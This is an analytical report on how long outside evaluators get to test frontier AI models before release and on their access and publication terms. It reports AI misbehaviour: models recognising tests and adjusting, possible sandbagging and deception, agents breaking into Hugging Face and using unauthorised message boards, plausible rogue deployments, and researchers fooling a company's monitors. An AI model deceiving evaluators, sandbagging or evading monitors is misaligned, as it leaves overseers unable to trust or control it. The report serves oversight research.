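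Anthropic's own staff were also short of time. They used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for its own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence the tests meant to measure it. It did not think the risk was significant with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own. This reasoning is somewhat circular if it relies on tests that the model helped to fix. An independent assessment of the model's alignment would have been especially useful here, but Apollo's did not take place.

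### Complaints or ordinary caveats

Researchers routinely state the limits of their work, so a sentence about limited time is not necessarily a complaint. One way to tell is whether the evaluator blames the developer, and hardly any do in these statements. METR's remark about simple scaffolds on o3 describes METR's own work, and METR also spent little time on elicitation for models that anyone could download. The American and British institutes wanted more time, but in the same sentence they also wanted more resources, which are not OpenAI's to provide. Even Apollo said the main obstacle was the model's awareness of testing.

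Evaluators make similar remarks even when nobody has rushed them. The institutes also wrote that their methods were still evolving, that they had measured only certain abilities, and that nobody should take their results as a sign that o1 was safe to release. These standard disclaimers should not count as refusals like Apollo's, because the institutes reported what they had measured.

However, mild wording is weak evidence that an evaluator was satisfied with its time and access. Evaluators depend on developers for access to the next model, and about half of the statements in the table appeared in a document that the developer published. An evaluator with a complaint would have good reason to describe it as a limitation of the evaluation.

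In miclchen's quotations, METR says its work on o3 took "only three weeks", while its evaluation of GPT-5 "took place over three weeks". The length was the same, but for GPT-5 METR had the model's reasoning text and OpenAI's answers to its questions. The "only" may have expressed dissatisfaction with the access to o3 as a whole, but it may also have been accidental, and a single word is weak evidence.

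According to miclchen, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that outside evaluators had worked at "fairly short notice" and with "very rapid turnaround". This is the frankest description of haste in the set, and it comes from a developer. Anthropic was describing its own arrangements, so it presumably doesn't regard the point as an accusation.

Most of the statements are ordinary caveats, and only Apollo's changed what the evaluator was willing to conclude. The caveats still matter, because if METR was right that more work would have raised o3's scores, the published scores were too low, whether or not anyone was at fault.

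### Whether testing windows shrank

The table does not show a general decline. The fairest comparison is between tests by the same evaluator for the same developer, and METR's work for OpenAI is the longest such series. METR had two weeks with the o1-preview family in September 2024 and one week with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It then had about three weeks each with o3 in April and GPT-5 in the summer, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The shortest period was for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not consider a frontier model.

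GPT-5 had the longest window in the table. According to miclchen's dates, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before release. METR's work took three of those four weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until release. Charnock and colleagues also saw some improvement in recent evaluations, with longer periods and more access to models' reasoning.

By contrast, the British institute's testing time for Anthropic fell. It received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday and Anthropic released the model the following Monday, so it had at most five working days before the launch day. It had eight days with Opus 4.5, starting on a Thursday, which included six working days if they were calendar days. It had three working days with Opus 4.6. The time halved between November 2025 and February 2026, but this compares only two tests, and the institute may have chosen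 to do a smaller test of Opus 4.6. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had a one-week window for both models, according to miclchen.

Outside testing periods for older models spanned months, but they cannot be compared with the later figures to calculate a decline from months to days. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the release. Its outside testers had versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, more than two months before the launch, and continued until late June. Both groups were large and tried successive versions by hand, and OpenAI did not say how long any one tester had access. The later figures are for single organisations that ran structured tests, usually on one or two checkpoints.

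Two weeks was probably also a tighter limit for testing a new model in late 2025 than in 2024, because models had become more capable. METR's estimate of models' time horizon rose more than fivefold between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR changed its task set along the way, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but the increase is clear. Evaluators need longer tasks to find the limits of a more capable model, and those tasks take longer to run and produce longer transcripts for staff to read.

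All of this depends on the disclosed testing windows, which are a minority. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI named five outside evaluators: METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the American and British institutes. It gave a duration only for METR. In the GPT-4.5 card, it gave a duration for METR but not for Apollo. The table has a window for six of METR's eleven partnership evaluations since August 2024.

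The missing cases could make testing windows look shorter or longer overall than they were. An evaluator has more reason to mention its time when that time was short, and a developer has more reason to publish a window it considers generous. The gaps are also uneven across companies. Outside OpenAI and Anthropic, miclchen found a figure for only one model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

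## Press reports of shortened testing and the companies' replies

Evaluators who publish under their own names rarely blame the developer for a short testing period, but people who spoke to reporters anonymously have been much blunter. The anonymous complaints appeared mainly in reports by the Washington Post in July 2024, the Financial Times in April 2025 and Axios in July 2026. OpenAI replied to the first two.

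### One week for GPT-4o

The Washington Post's report, which the Sun Journal also printed, was mostly about OpenAI's own safety staff. OpenAI had recently adopted its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. Three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, said some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers squeezed the work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

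They complained about the process, and none of them is quoted as calling GPT-4o dangerous. According to the Post, employees had expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names, but neither can confirm the report that testing was squeezed into one week. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote in general terms that safety had lost out to "shiny products". William Saunders described safety work being rushed before release dates, but he left in February, before these tests.

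A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed to the Post that the tests had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with the company's leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also did dry runs in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

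The dry runs answer part of the complaint well, because they let staff start testing as soon as they had the model. The fallback plan is less reassuring, because it could help only if the tests found a danger, and hurried tests are more likely to miss one than to raise a false alarm. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time for its analysis.

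OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners. She pointed to "extensive internal and external" tests and to multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for further safety work. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* that the voice feature had been delayed until the autumn. Held also said that OpenAI had committed to giving the process more time in future.

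Outsiders can hardly check that promise, because it was about OpenAI's own tests and nearly all the testing periods that have become public are for outside evaluators. Readers of the Post also couldn't compare its account with OpenAI's until the company published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, four weeks after the Post's report and almost three months after the launch.

### Days for o3

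The Financial Times published its report on 11 April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

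They also complained about which models OpenAI tested. The company had committed to checking whether its models could help with misuse such as making biological weapons, which can involve fine-tuning a model on specialist data to see how capable it becomes. It had done this only for older, weaker models. It also ran safety tests on checkpoints instead of the versions it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

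OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods. It also said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

The answer on checkpoints is doubtful as a general rule, because the final o1-preview did much better than the near-final version in OpenAI's own hacking tests. Other models may have changed less before release. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3, which partly addresses the complaint, but METR's results came from the earlier checkpoints.

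OpenAI had narrowed its promise about fine-tuning. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a new version of the policy, came out four days after the Financial Times report, so OpenAI had presumably settled most of it beforehand. The framework ties the effort in testing to the access that users will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. OpenAI could therefore skip fine-tuning for a model that people can only use through its own services.

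This rule has some justification, because users without the weights can't retrain a model as they like, and the framework calls for new tests if OpenAI later lets them fine-tune it. But fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Those abilities may matter even if no user ever trains the model, because someone may eventually find a prompt that brings them out.

### Can automated tests replace time?

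OpenAI explains in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it automates testing to keep pace with reasoning models, which can improve often, sometimes without a major new training run. It runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every model the policy covers. It also does "deep dives", using human experts, laboratory studies or independent evaluators to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

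Before testing, OpenAI decides what score on each automated test would suggest a dangerous level of ability. If a model scores below these thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the ability and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive.

Experts do the slow work once, and staff reuse the result for several releases. This can save a lot of time without losing much, as long as new models resemble the ones on which OpenAI validated its tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, describes the plan similarly, with quick tests run routinely and rigorous ones less often.

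The arrangement is weakest when a model works in a new way. o1-preview, for example, scored poorly until METR adapted its scaffold. An automated test with an equally unsuitable scaffold would have given a low score, which is a reason to stop testing under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem in the framework, which describes the automated tests as measuring "proxies" for dangerous abilities and treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

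Automation can shorten the time it takes to run and score existing tests. It helps much less with trials that use human volunteers or with designing tests for dangers nobody has measured before. OpenAI's automation also doesn't speed up testing by METR or Apollo, which have their own tasks and their own staff to read the transcripts. Automation is therefore a better reply to the complaint in the Financial Times about OpenAI's staff than to the one about outside groups.

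### What the six months measured

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* gives the testing time for GPT-4 as "up to" six months. OpenAI first recruited outside experts about seven months before it released the model, so the six-month figure probably covers the whole testing period.

| Model and period | Whose work it covers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, six months | Probably all testing before release |
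| GPT-4o, early March to late June 2024 | Outside testers as a group, including some weeks after the launch |
| GPT-4o, one week | OpenAI's own tests under the Preparedness Framework |
| o3, "just days" | OpenAI staff and outside groups that the coverage does not name |
| o3, 15 days | METR alone |

Depending on the measure, a critic could correctly say that GPT-4o's testing took a week, and OpenAI could correctly say that it took nearly four months. The choice of measure also matters for GPT-4, because ARC, the model's best-known outside evaluator, began its tests only in early 2023, far less than six months before the release.

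The fall from six months to days therefore does not measure how much time any one evaluator lost. METR had 15 days with o3, which is longer than most people would mean by "just days", though other outside groups may well have had less.

Even so, testing probably did get shorter overall. Eight people is a substantial number of sources for such a story, and OpenAI defended itself by saying that automation let it spend less time on testing, which concedes that it did. The dispute was about whether the shorter tests were good enough.

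The best evidence that a week of testing might not be enough comes from one of the newspaper's sources, who said that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work. But those testers were exploring an unfamiliar kind of model largely by hand. Once they had found a danger, OpenAI could write an automated test to check the next model for it on the first day. Automation therefore saves the most time on known dangers, and finding an ability that nobody has thought to test for might still take two months.

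### Shared access in 2026

The complaint came up again in July 2026 in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published the week after news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Some testers said they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often had to share one rate-limited connection to the model with other testers, so they quickly reached the limit and couldn't run large evaluations.

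Sharing a connection can restrict an evaluator as much as a shorter deadline. If five evaluators divide a limit of 1 million tokens a minute equally, each gets 200,000, and an evaluation that would have taken 33 hours at the full rate takes a week. The developer could truthfully report that all five had access for seven days, but none would have had time to correct a mistake and run the tests again.

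Axios did not say how many testers had complained or which companies they meant, and the article includes no reply from OpenAI or any other developer. The testing periods that evaluators and developers have disclosed support part of the claim. The UK's AI Security Institute had less time with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, but METR's time with OpenAI's models has not steadily declined. There is little to compare for the models released just before the article.

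Evaluators also face obstacles that developers don't control, such as the cost of building some tests, which a longer testing period would not reduce. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a well-known hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

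Some evaluators now think the period before release is the wrong one to extend. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote on X that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face fits his argument because it happened during testing. If he is right, giving evaluators more time before release could still leave the more dangerous period unexamined.

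### How METR's caveat on o3 became news

METR published its results on o3 five days after the Financial Times report and remarked that it had done the work "in a relatively short time." TechCrunch based a headline on this remark, reporting that OpenAI's partner said it had "relatively little time" with the company's newest models. Readers who had seen the Financial Times report that week could easily take the headline as confirmation from a named evaluator.

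A repost of the TechCrunch article carries a note, dated 27 April 2025, that METR did not mean it had less time with o3 than with o1. The public figures are consistent with this. By OpenAI's count, METR tested o3 and o4-mini for 15 days. It had two weeks with o1-preview and o1-mini the previous autumn, though neither was the finished o1.

By "relatively short", METR could have meant short compared with its earlier work or short for the amount of testing o3 needed. If the note is accurate, the second reading is the better one. METR's caveat about the scores still holds under that reading, but it is no longer evidence that OpenAI had cut METR's time.

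METR's wording elsewhere also suggests routine caution. It called its work on o3 a "preliminary evaluation", but it used the same phrase for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, the year before, for o1-preview.

### Signed and unnamed criticism

METR could have the record corrected because its name was on the original statement. It also said in its caveat that more work would probably have raised o3's scores, so readers knew which result to doubt and in which direction. They can compare that caveat with the length of the evaluation and the description of the scaffold in the same report.

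Anonymous sources can say things that no evaluator has put in a report on a model. One person familiar with o3's testing called the hurry "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster", according to Windows Central. The Post's sources described the launch party and the pressure on staff, which would hardly belong in a technical report. But outsiders can't tell which groups had only days with o3, or which tests they left out. It is also unclear whether the eight people who spoke to the Financial Times saw eight different evaluations or the same one.

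Details can also change when other outlets repeat the story. The Post described its three sources only as familiar with the matter, but the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) attributed the disclosure to members of the safety team. The sources could not correct this publicly without revealing who they were.

The OpenAI representative who told the Post that one week was sufficient was anonymous, as were the people who complained, so readers are no better able to check his judgement than theirs.

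If a danger emerges later, an evaluator that complained anonymously can't take credit for its warning without admitting that it was the source, and the complaint may have broken its non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator that complains under its own name risks losing access to the next model. Lawrence Chan, who spoke to Axios by name about the need to stay on companies' good side, had already left METR.

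Despite these weaknesses, the unnamed sources probably drew a stronger response from OpenAI in 2024 than a mild caveat would have. In reply to the Post's questions, the company acknowledged that the timing had been tight and promised more time in future.

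## Whether evaluators lost access after speaking

OpenAI let METR test its next major model, GPT-5, less than four months after METR published its caveat on o3. *Featured Research*, METR's dated list of its work, includes later tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol in partnership with OpenAI and of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic. METR's public statements therefore did not end its access to either company's models. They could still have led to smaller losses, such as a shorter testing window or no access to a particular model, and an evaluator that spoke more bluntly might have fared worse.

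### METR's test of GPT-5

METR had three weeks with gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length. According to OpenAI's system card, the company gave METR all the key background information it requested and let it read the model's reasoning in some of the tests.

METR examined whether the model might make AI researchers more than ten times faster, whether it might mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, and whether it might be capable of "rogue replication", which means getting and keeping the resources to run without humans. METR tentatively concluded that all three dangers were unlikely, and expected them to remain so after a further improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

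The main evidence was a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. This was in line with the long-term trend, and METR considered it far below what the three dangers would require. METR also checked whether flaws in its own tasks were lowering the score. The model never succeeded on at least seven tasks, and METR was confident that these failures reflected real limits.

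The reasoning text let METR look for sandbagging, which it could not rule out for o3. An automated monitor based on o4-mini checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. Staff read some of the reasoning and saw that the model sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was in. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on, but in others it guessed wrong.

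METR had not taken rigorous precautions against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, so a capable enough model could have done so undetected. METR thought this would have required an unlikely jump in the model's abilities or a change in how accurately its reasoning text reflected its thinking.

### The assurance checklist

METR could not tell from outside whether such a jump had happened, so it asked OpenAI. The checklist covered three assumptions behind METR's conclusions:

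- Training had not made the test results misleading. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly pushed the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or sabotage. OpenAI answered that METR's measurements fitted the trend it expected from the growth in training, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
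- METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew. OpenAI answered that it knew of no evidence directly against them, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

The developer's answer about elicitation partly makes up for a short testing period. An evaluator can't try every scaffold in three weeks, but the developer has had longer with the model and may know of a better one. This only helps if the developer answers honestly and has searched hard enough for better scaffolds itself. METR said the background information gave it much more confidence than it had in its earlier pre-release evaluations. In its *Progress Report* (2025) for that summer, METR added that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

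OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. According to Sato, the redactions covered details and wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about METR's interim report to OpenAI. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. The public documents therefore include a summary of OpenAI's answers but not the full exchange.

METR also made a more basic criticism than the one about o3. It said that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would have passed before it received the model, because OpenAI could already use the model internally and thieves could already steal its weights. OpenAI included this criticism in its system card, and three months later gave METR another unreleased model.

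### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI again supplied reasoning text and answers to the checklist, which had two new items. One was whether the model had unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage safety or security at OpenAI. The other was whether METR's assumptions about progress over the next six months were reasonable, and OpenAI shared confidential information to help METR judge this. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens per task attempt, its highest budget up to then.

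METR collected its main results in less than the quoted "two weeks". It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, which OpenAI declared final on 11 November. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after this warning, so it had only two days to gather them before sending OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, and at most a week before publishing on 19 November, the day of the release.

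METR could also see less of the model's reasoning than it wanted. The connection that displayed the reasoning did not have zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of what an evaluator sends. METR requires zero data retention for its private tasks, so it probably could not run them over that connection. It examined reasoning from 81 runs, mostly on other tests, and hoped to examine reasoning from all its main tests in future.

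None of this looks like punishment. A bug late in training is an ordinary problem, and METR had better information than it had for o3. But a technical setting or a late change to the model can greatly reduce an evaluator's access even when the developer truthfully reports a two-week evaluation.

### The gaps in METR's record

METR lists no joint evaluation of an OpenAI model between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, a gap of just over seven months. The gap for Anthropic is longer, from 4 April 2025 to 22 September 2026. Both companies released several models in these periods. However, METR did other work with them, which it lists separately from its model evaluations.

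| Published | Developer | Joint work with METR |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | Evaluation of GPT-5 |
| 23 October 2025 | OpenAI | Review of the methods for assessing gpt-oss, a model with public weights |
| 28 October 2025 | Anthropic | Review of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models |
| 19 November 2025 | OpenAI | Evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| 12 March 2026 | Anthropic | Review of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 |
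| 26 March 2026 | Anthropic | Attempts to defeat its monitoring of internal AI agents |
| 8 May 2026 | Anthropic | Review of its report on the risks of automated research |
| 19 May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Assessment of the AI agents they used internally |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI | Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI | Investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face |
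| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic | Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 |

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, METR got more access than in a usual evaluation before release. Each of the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore giving METR deep access in the middle of both gaps.

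METR had also changed its priorities. In its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, it announced regular assessments of each company as a whole, an idea that grew out of its work on GPT-5. By June 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called this approach "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. An evaluator with this view has less reason to seek a joint test of every new model.

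METR also has limited staff. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that measuring one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, and warns that METR may skip some releases. METR measured GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 during the OpenAI gap but listed no joint report on any of them.

These explanations fit the OpenAI gap better than the Anthropic one, which began months before METR announced its new approach. METR measured Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025 but did not list either as a joint evaluation. METR's reports give no reason for this. Anthropic may have preferred not to have joint tests, or METR may have preferred to spend its time elsewhere.

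METR may also have had more access than its list of joint reports suggests. It added Claude Sonnet 4.5 to its published time horizons on 30 September 2025, the day after Anthropic released the model. If the measurement took the usual one to two weeks, METR must have had the model before the public did.

The gaps between the models METR received are hard to explain as punishment for its public statements. METR's caveat on o3 made headlines, yet OpenAI gave it another model within four months. The gap was longer with Anthropic, although METR had written only that most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a single week.

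### Apollo, SecureBio and the British institute

Apollo's record up to the start of 2026 resembles METR's. Apollo tested GPT-5 a few months after its comments on o3, with rate-limited access to the model's reasoning. It used 26 tests and more than 4,600 samples, according to OpenAI, and found deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. It also warned that GPT-5 often reasoned about the purpose of a test.

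Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 is a better test of whether evaluators lose access after speaking, because it deprived Anthropic of an outside result on the model's alignment. Apollo kept its relationship with at least one leading developer, though not necessarily with Anthropic. The newsletter thezvi reported that in November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo as one of four organisations that would work inside the company.

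Comparing the terms Anthropic offered Apollo before and after the refusal would be more informative. Anthropic's stated interest in further outside testing is friendly but not a commitment. Even if Apollo did not test Anthropic's next models, it could be because Apollo needed time to build tests the models would not recognise.

Five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, another outside evaluator, METR (2026), published its review of the company's argument that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's own assessment. METR drew on its measurement of the model's time horizon and on preliminary results from several unreleased tests. A developer that loses one evaluator's verdict can therefore still get an opinion from another, which leaves the first with less bargaining power.

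SecureBio has kept working with OpenAI, but it has said little that could have offended the company. It tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its GPT-5 results include a version without refusals dated 26 July, so SecureBio had at most 12 days with that version if it finished before the launch. For GPT-5.5, it gave only the dates of its work and made no complaint.

The British institute had asked for longer evaluations in its report on o1. Four months later, OpenAI named it among the outside evaluators of o3, and from September 2025 to February 2026 it tested three Anthropic models. It got less time with Anthropic's models over those months, but it had published only the dates of those tests and no complaints about them. Dropping a government evaluator is also awkward for a company, because the same government may later regulate the company.

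### Why continued access proves little

In four recorded cases, evaluators publicly stated a caveat or request and later did more testing for the same developer. METR did this after commenting on its tests of o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3, and the American and British institutes did it after commenting on theirs of o1. If each statement had carried a 40% chance of ending the evaluator's access, there would still be about a 13% chance (0.6⁴) that no evaluator would have lost access. Four cases therefore can't rule out even a substantial risk of losing access, especially since all of them involve OpenAI and three involve METR.

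The evaluators had also worded their statements carefully. METR acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected the Frontier Risk Report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. That is a reasonable standard for a careful report, but METR's good relations with developers may partly result from this restraint. A developer that tolerates a sentence about "a relatively short time" might not tolerate being publicly accused of withholding a model to protect a launch date.

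If a developer turned an evaluator away, outsiders would have trouble finding out. The evaluator would have no test results to publish and no section in a system card, and it might keep quiet in the hope of getting access to the next model. A non-disclosure agreement might also cover its discussions with the company. Even METR's pilot allowed companies to withdraw without public disclosure before they approved the use of their information. Four companies completed the pilot, but outsiders can't tell whether any others started and withdrew.

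Developers have their own reasons to keep a well-known evaluator. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI ranks highest on risk assessment partly because it works with a diverse group of outside testers. METR is particularly visible, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls METR's graph of time horizons the most watched measure of AI progress. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped working with METR, journalists would probably ask why. They might never notice if either company replaced a small contractor, so METR's experience is weak evidence of the risk to smaller evaluators.

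A reader who commented on METR's post about the report thought the dependence was still unequal: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The assurance checklist supports this view. It made METR more confident about GPT-5, but only the developer can answer its questions, so METR could not reach its strongest conclusions without access.

The best evidence that developers tolerate criticism is that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave METR further models after it published unwelcome findings. In March 2026, METR reported that, in a three-week exercise inside Anthropic, its researcher had disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. In May, it reported that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

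This is evidence that evaluators can report some bad news without losing access, but the same may not be true of complaints about access itself. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, so the company presumably wanted to learn where its monitors were weak. A developer can fix a weak monitor and take credit for inviting the test, but it gains much less from a public statement that it gave an evaluator too little time.

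### Testing without the developer

An evaluator that loses early access can still test a model once the public can use it. METR regularly tests publicly available models. It lists its reports on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a later group of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement", and it measures the time horizons of many others.

METR does much the same work after a release as before one. It runs each of its main tasks six times. It estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but software failures and faulty tasks often force it to restart. Several people then review any runs that look like cheating. METR's policy is to publish once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind.

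The evaluator gains time and independence. It has no launch deadline to meet, and it tests the version that people use. METR can also publish what it learned from public access without the developer's approval. For models such as GPT-5 and Claude, however, the evaluator still partly depends on the developer because it reaches them through the developer's service, and METR uses free tokens from the companies for some of its work. Models with public weights avoid this problem because anyone can run a copy.

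An evaluator who tests a public model can see how it behaves in those tests, but not whether OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist would have been reassuring. If the model is closed, the evaluator usually also lacks access to its raw reasoning and to a version that doesn't refuse requests, so a poor score is harder to interpret.

The results also come too late to influence the release. METR published its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, 15 days after the launch. The delay is longer for dangers from internal use. In its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR initially assumed that OpenAI might have used similarly capable models internally 60 days before the release. If that is typical, an evaluator that starts on launch day and needs two weeks will report about two and a half months after the developer began using a similarly capable model. Without the company's cooperation,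 an evaluator can't test a model the company never releases.

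## What evaluators leave unsaid or let companies review

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with evaluators who criticised them, but those evaluators may have kept their access partly by holding back some criticism. Readers can sometimes see where a developer removed something from a report, but hardly ever where an evaluator softened a passage or decided not to write it.

### What the contracts allow

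An evaluator with access to an unreleased model may learn things competitors would like to know, such as how the developer trained it. Developers therefore want to read evaluators' reports before publication. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its report without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly ask the firms they work with to accept this restriction.

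The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A new training method, for example, may interest competitors and may also have made a model's written reasoning less reliable. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. If the contract requires the developer's consent, the developer makes the final decision.

How much control a developer has over a report depends on the type of review. If the developer can only comment, the evaluator can ignore the comments. If it can redact, it can remove facts but not rewrite the conclusions. If its approval is required, it can stop the whole report. OpenAI's contracts have required its written approval, but in October 2026, while negotiating new agreements, it told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice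 is to redact confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

Apollo's November 2026 terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Readers could still be left with a criticism of OpenAI but without the evidence they need to check it.

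Anthropic and METR tried the reverse arrangement in October 2025, when Anthropic wrote its own report on the risk of sabotage by its models and showed METR the unredacted text. METR (2025) then publicly judged that the redactions were "justified on balance" and that the public version accurately indicated them. This gave readers an outsider's assurance that Anthropic had not hidden anything important, though Anthropic had written the case METR reviewed.

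Evaluators also have their own rules about what to keep confidential. METR has a policy that sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and covers METR's relationships with developers and its access to unreleased models. The policy also gives staff standard responses to sensitive questions. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from METR's silence that it had no dispute over access.

### Six days at OpenAI

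The best-documented case of publication review is the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the process.

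On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. Six were close to questions that METR had published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI was investigating and fixing the problem.

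OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. An agreed scope can limit criticism more than any redaction, because the evaluator never collects evidence outside it.

OpenAI had planned one two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and asked for more. OpenAI gave them about 200 more and a much larger set of messages between the agents, but the messages arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

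The evaluators then proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead with what they had if they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would have taken substantial extra time. It invited them back for two days to ask questions and continue their analysis.

During this second visit, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They took a random sample of 100 messages, looked for the agents that had written the 15 about the attack, and found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators again and gave them a set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the old set. They now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

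| Draft sent to OpenAI | Transcripts behind it | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August, revised 2 August | About 285, in selected sets | Comments on 2 August and an invitation to return |
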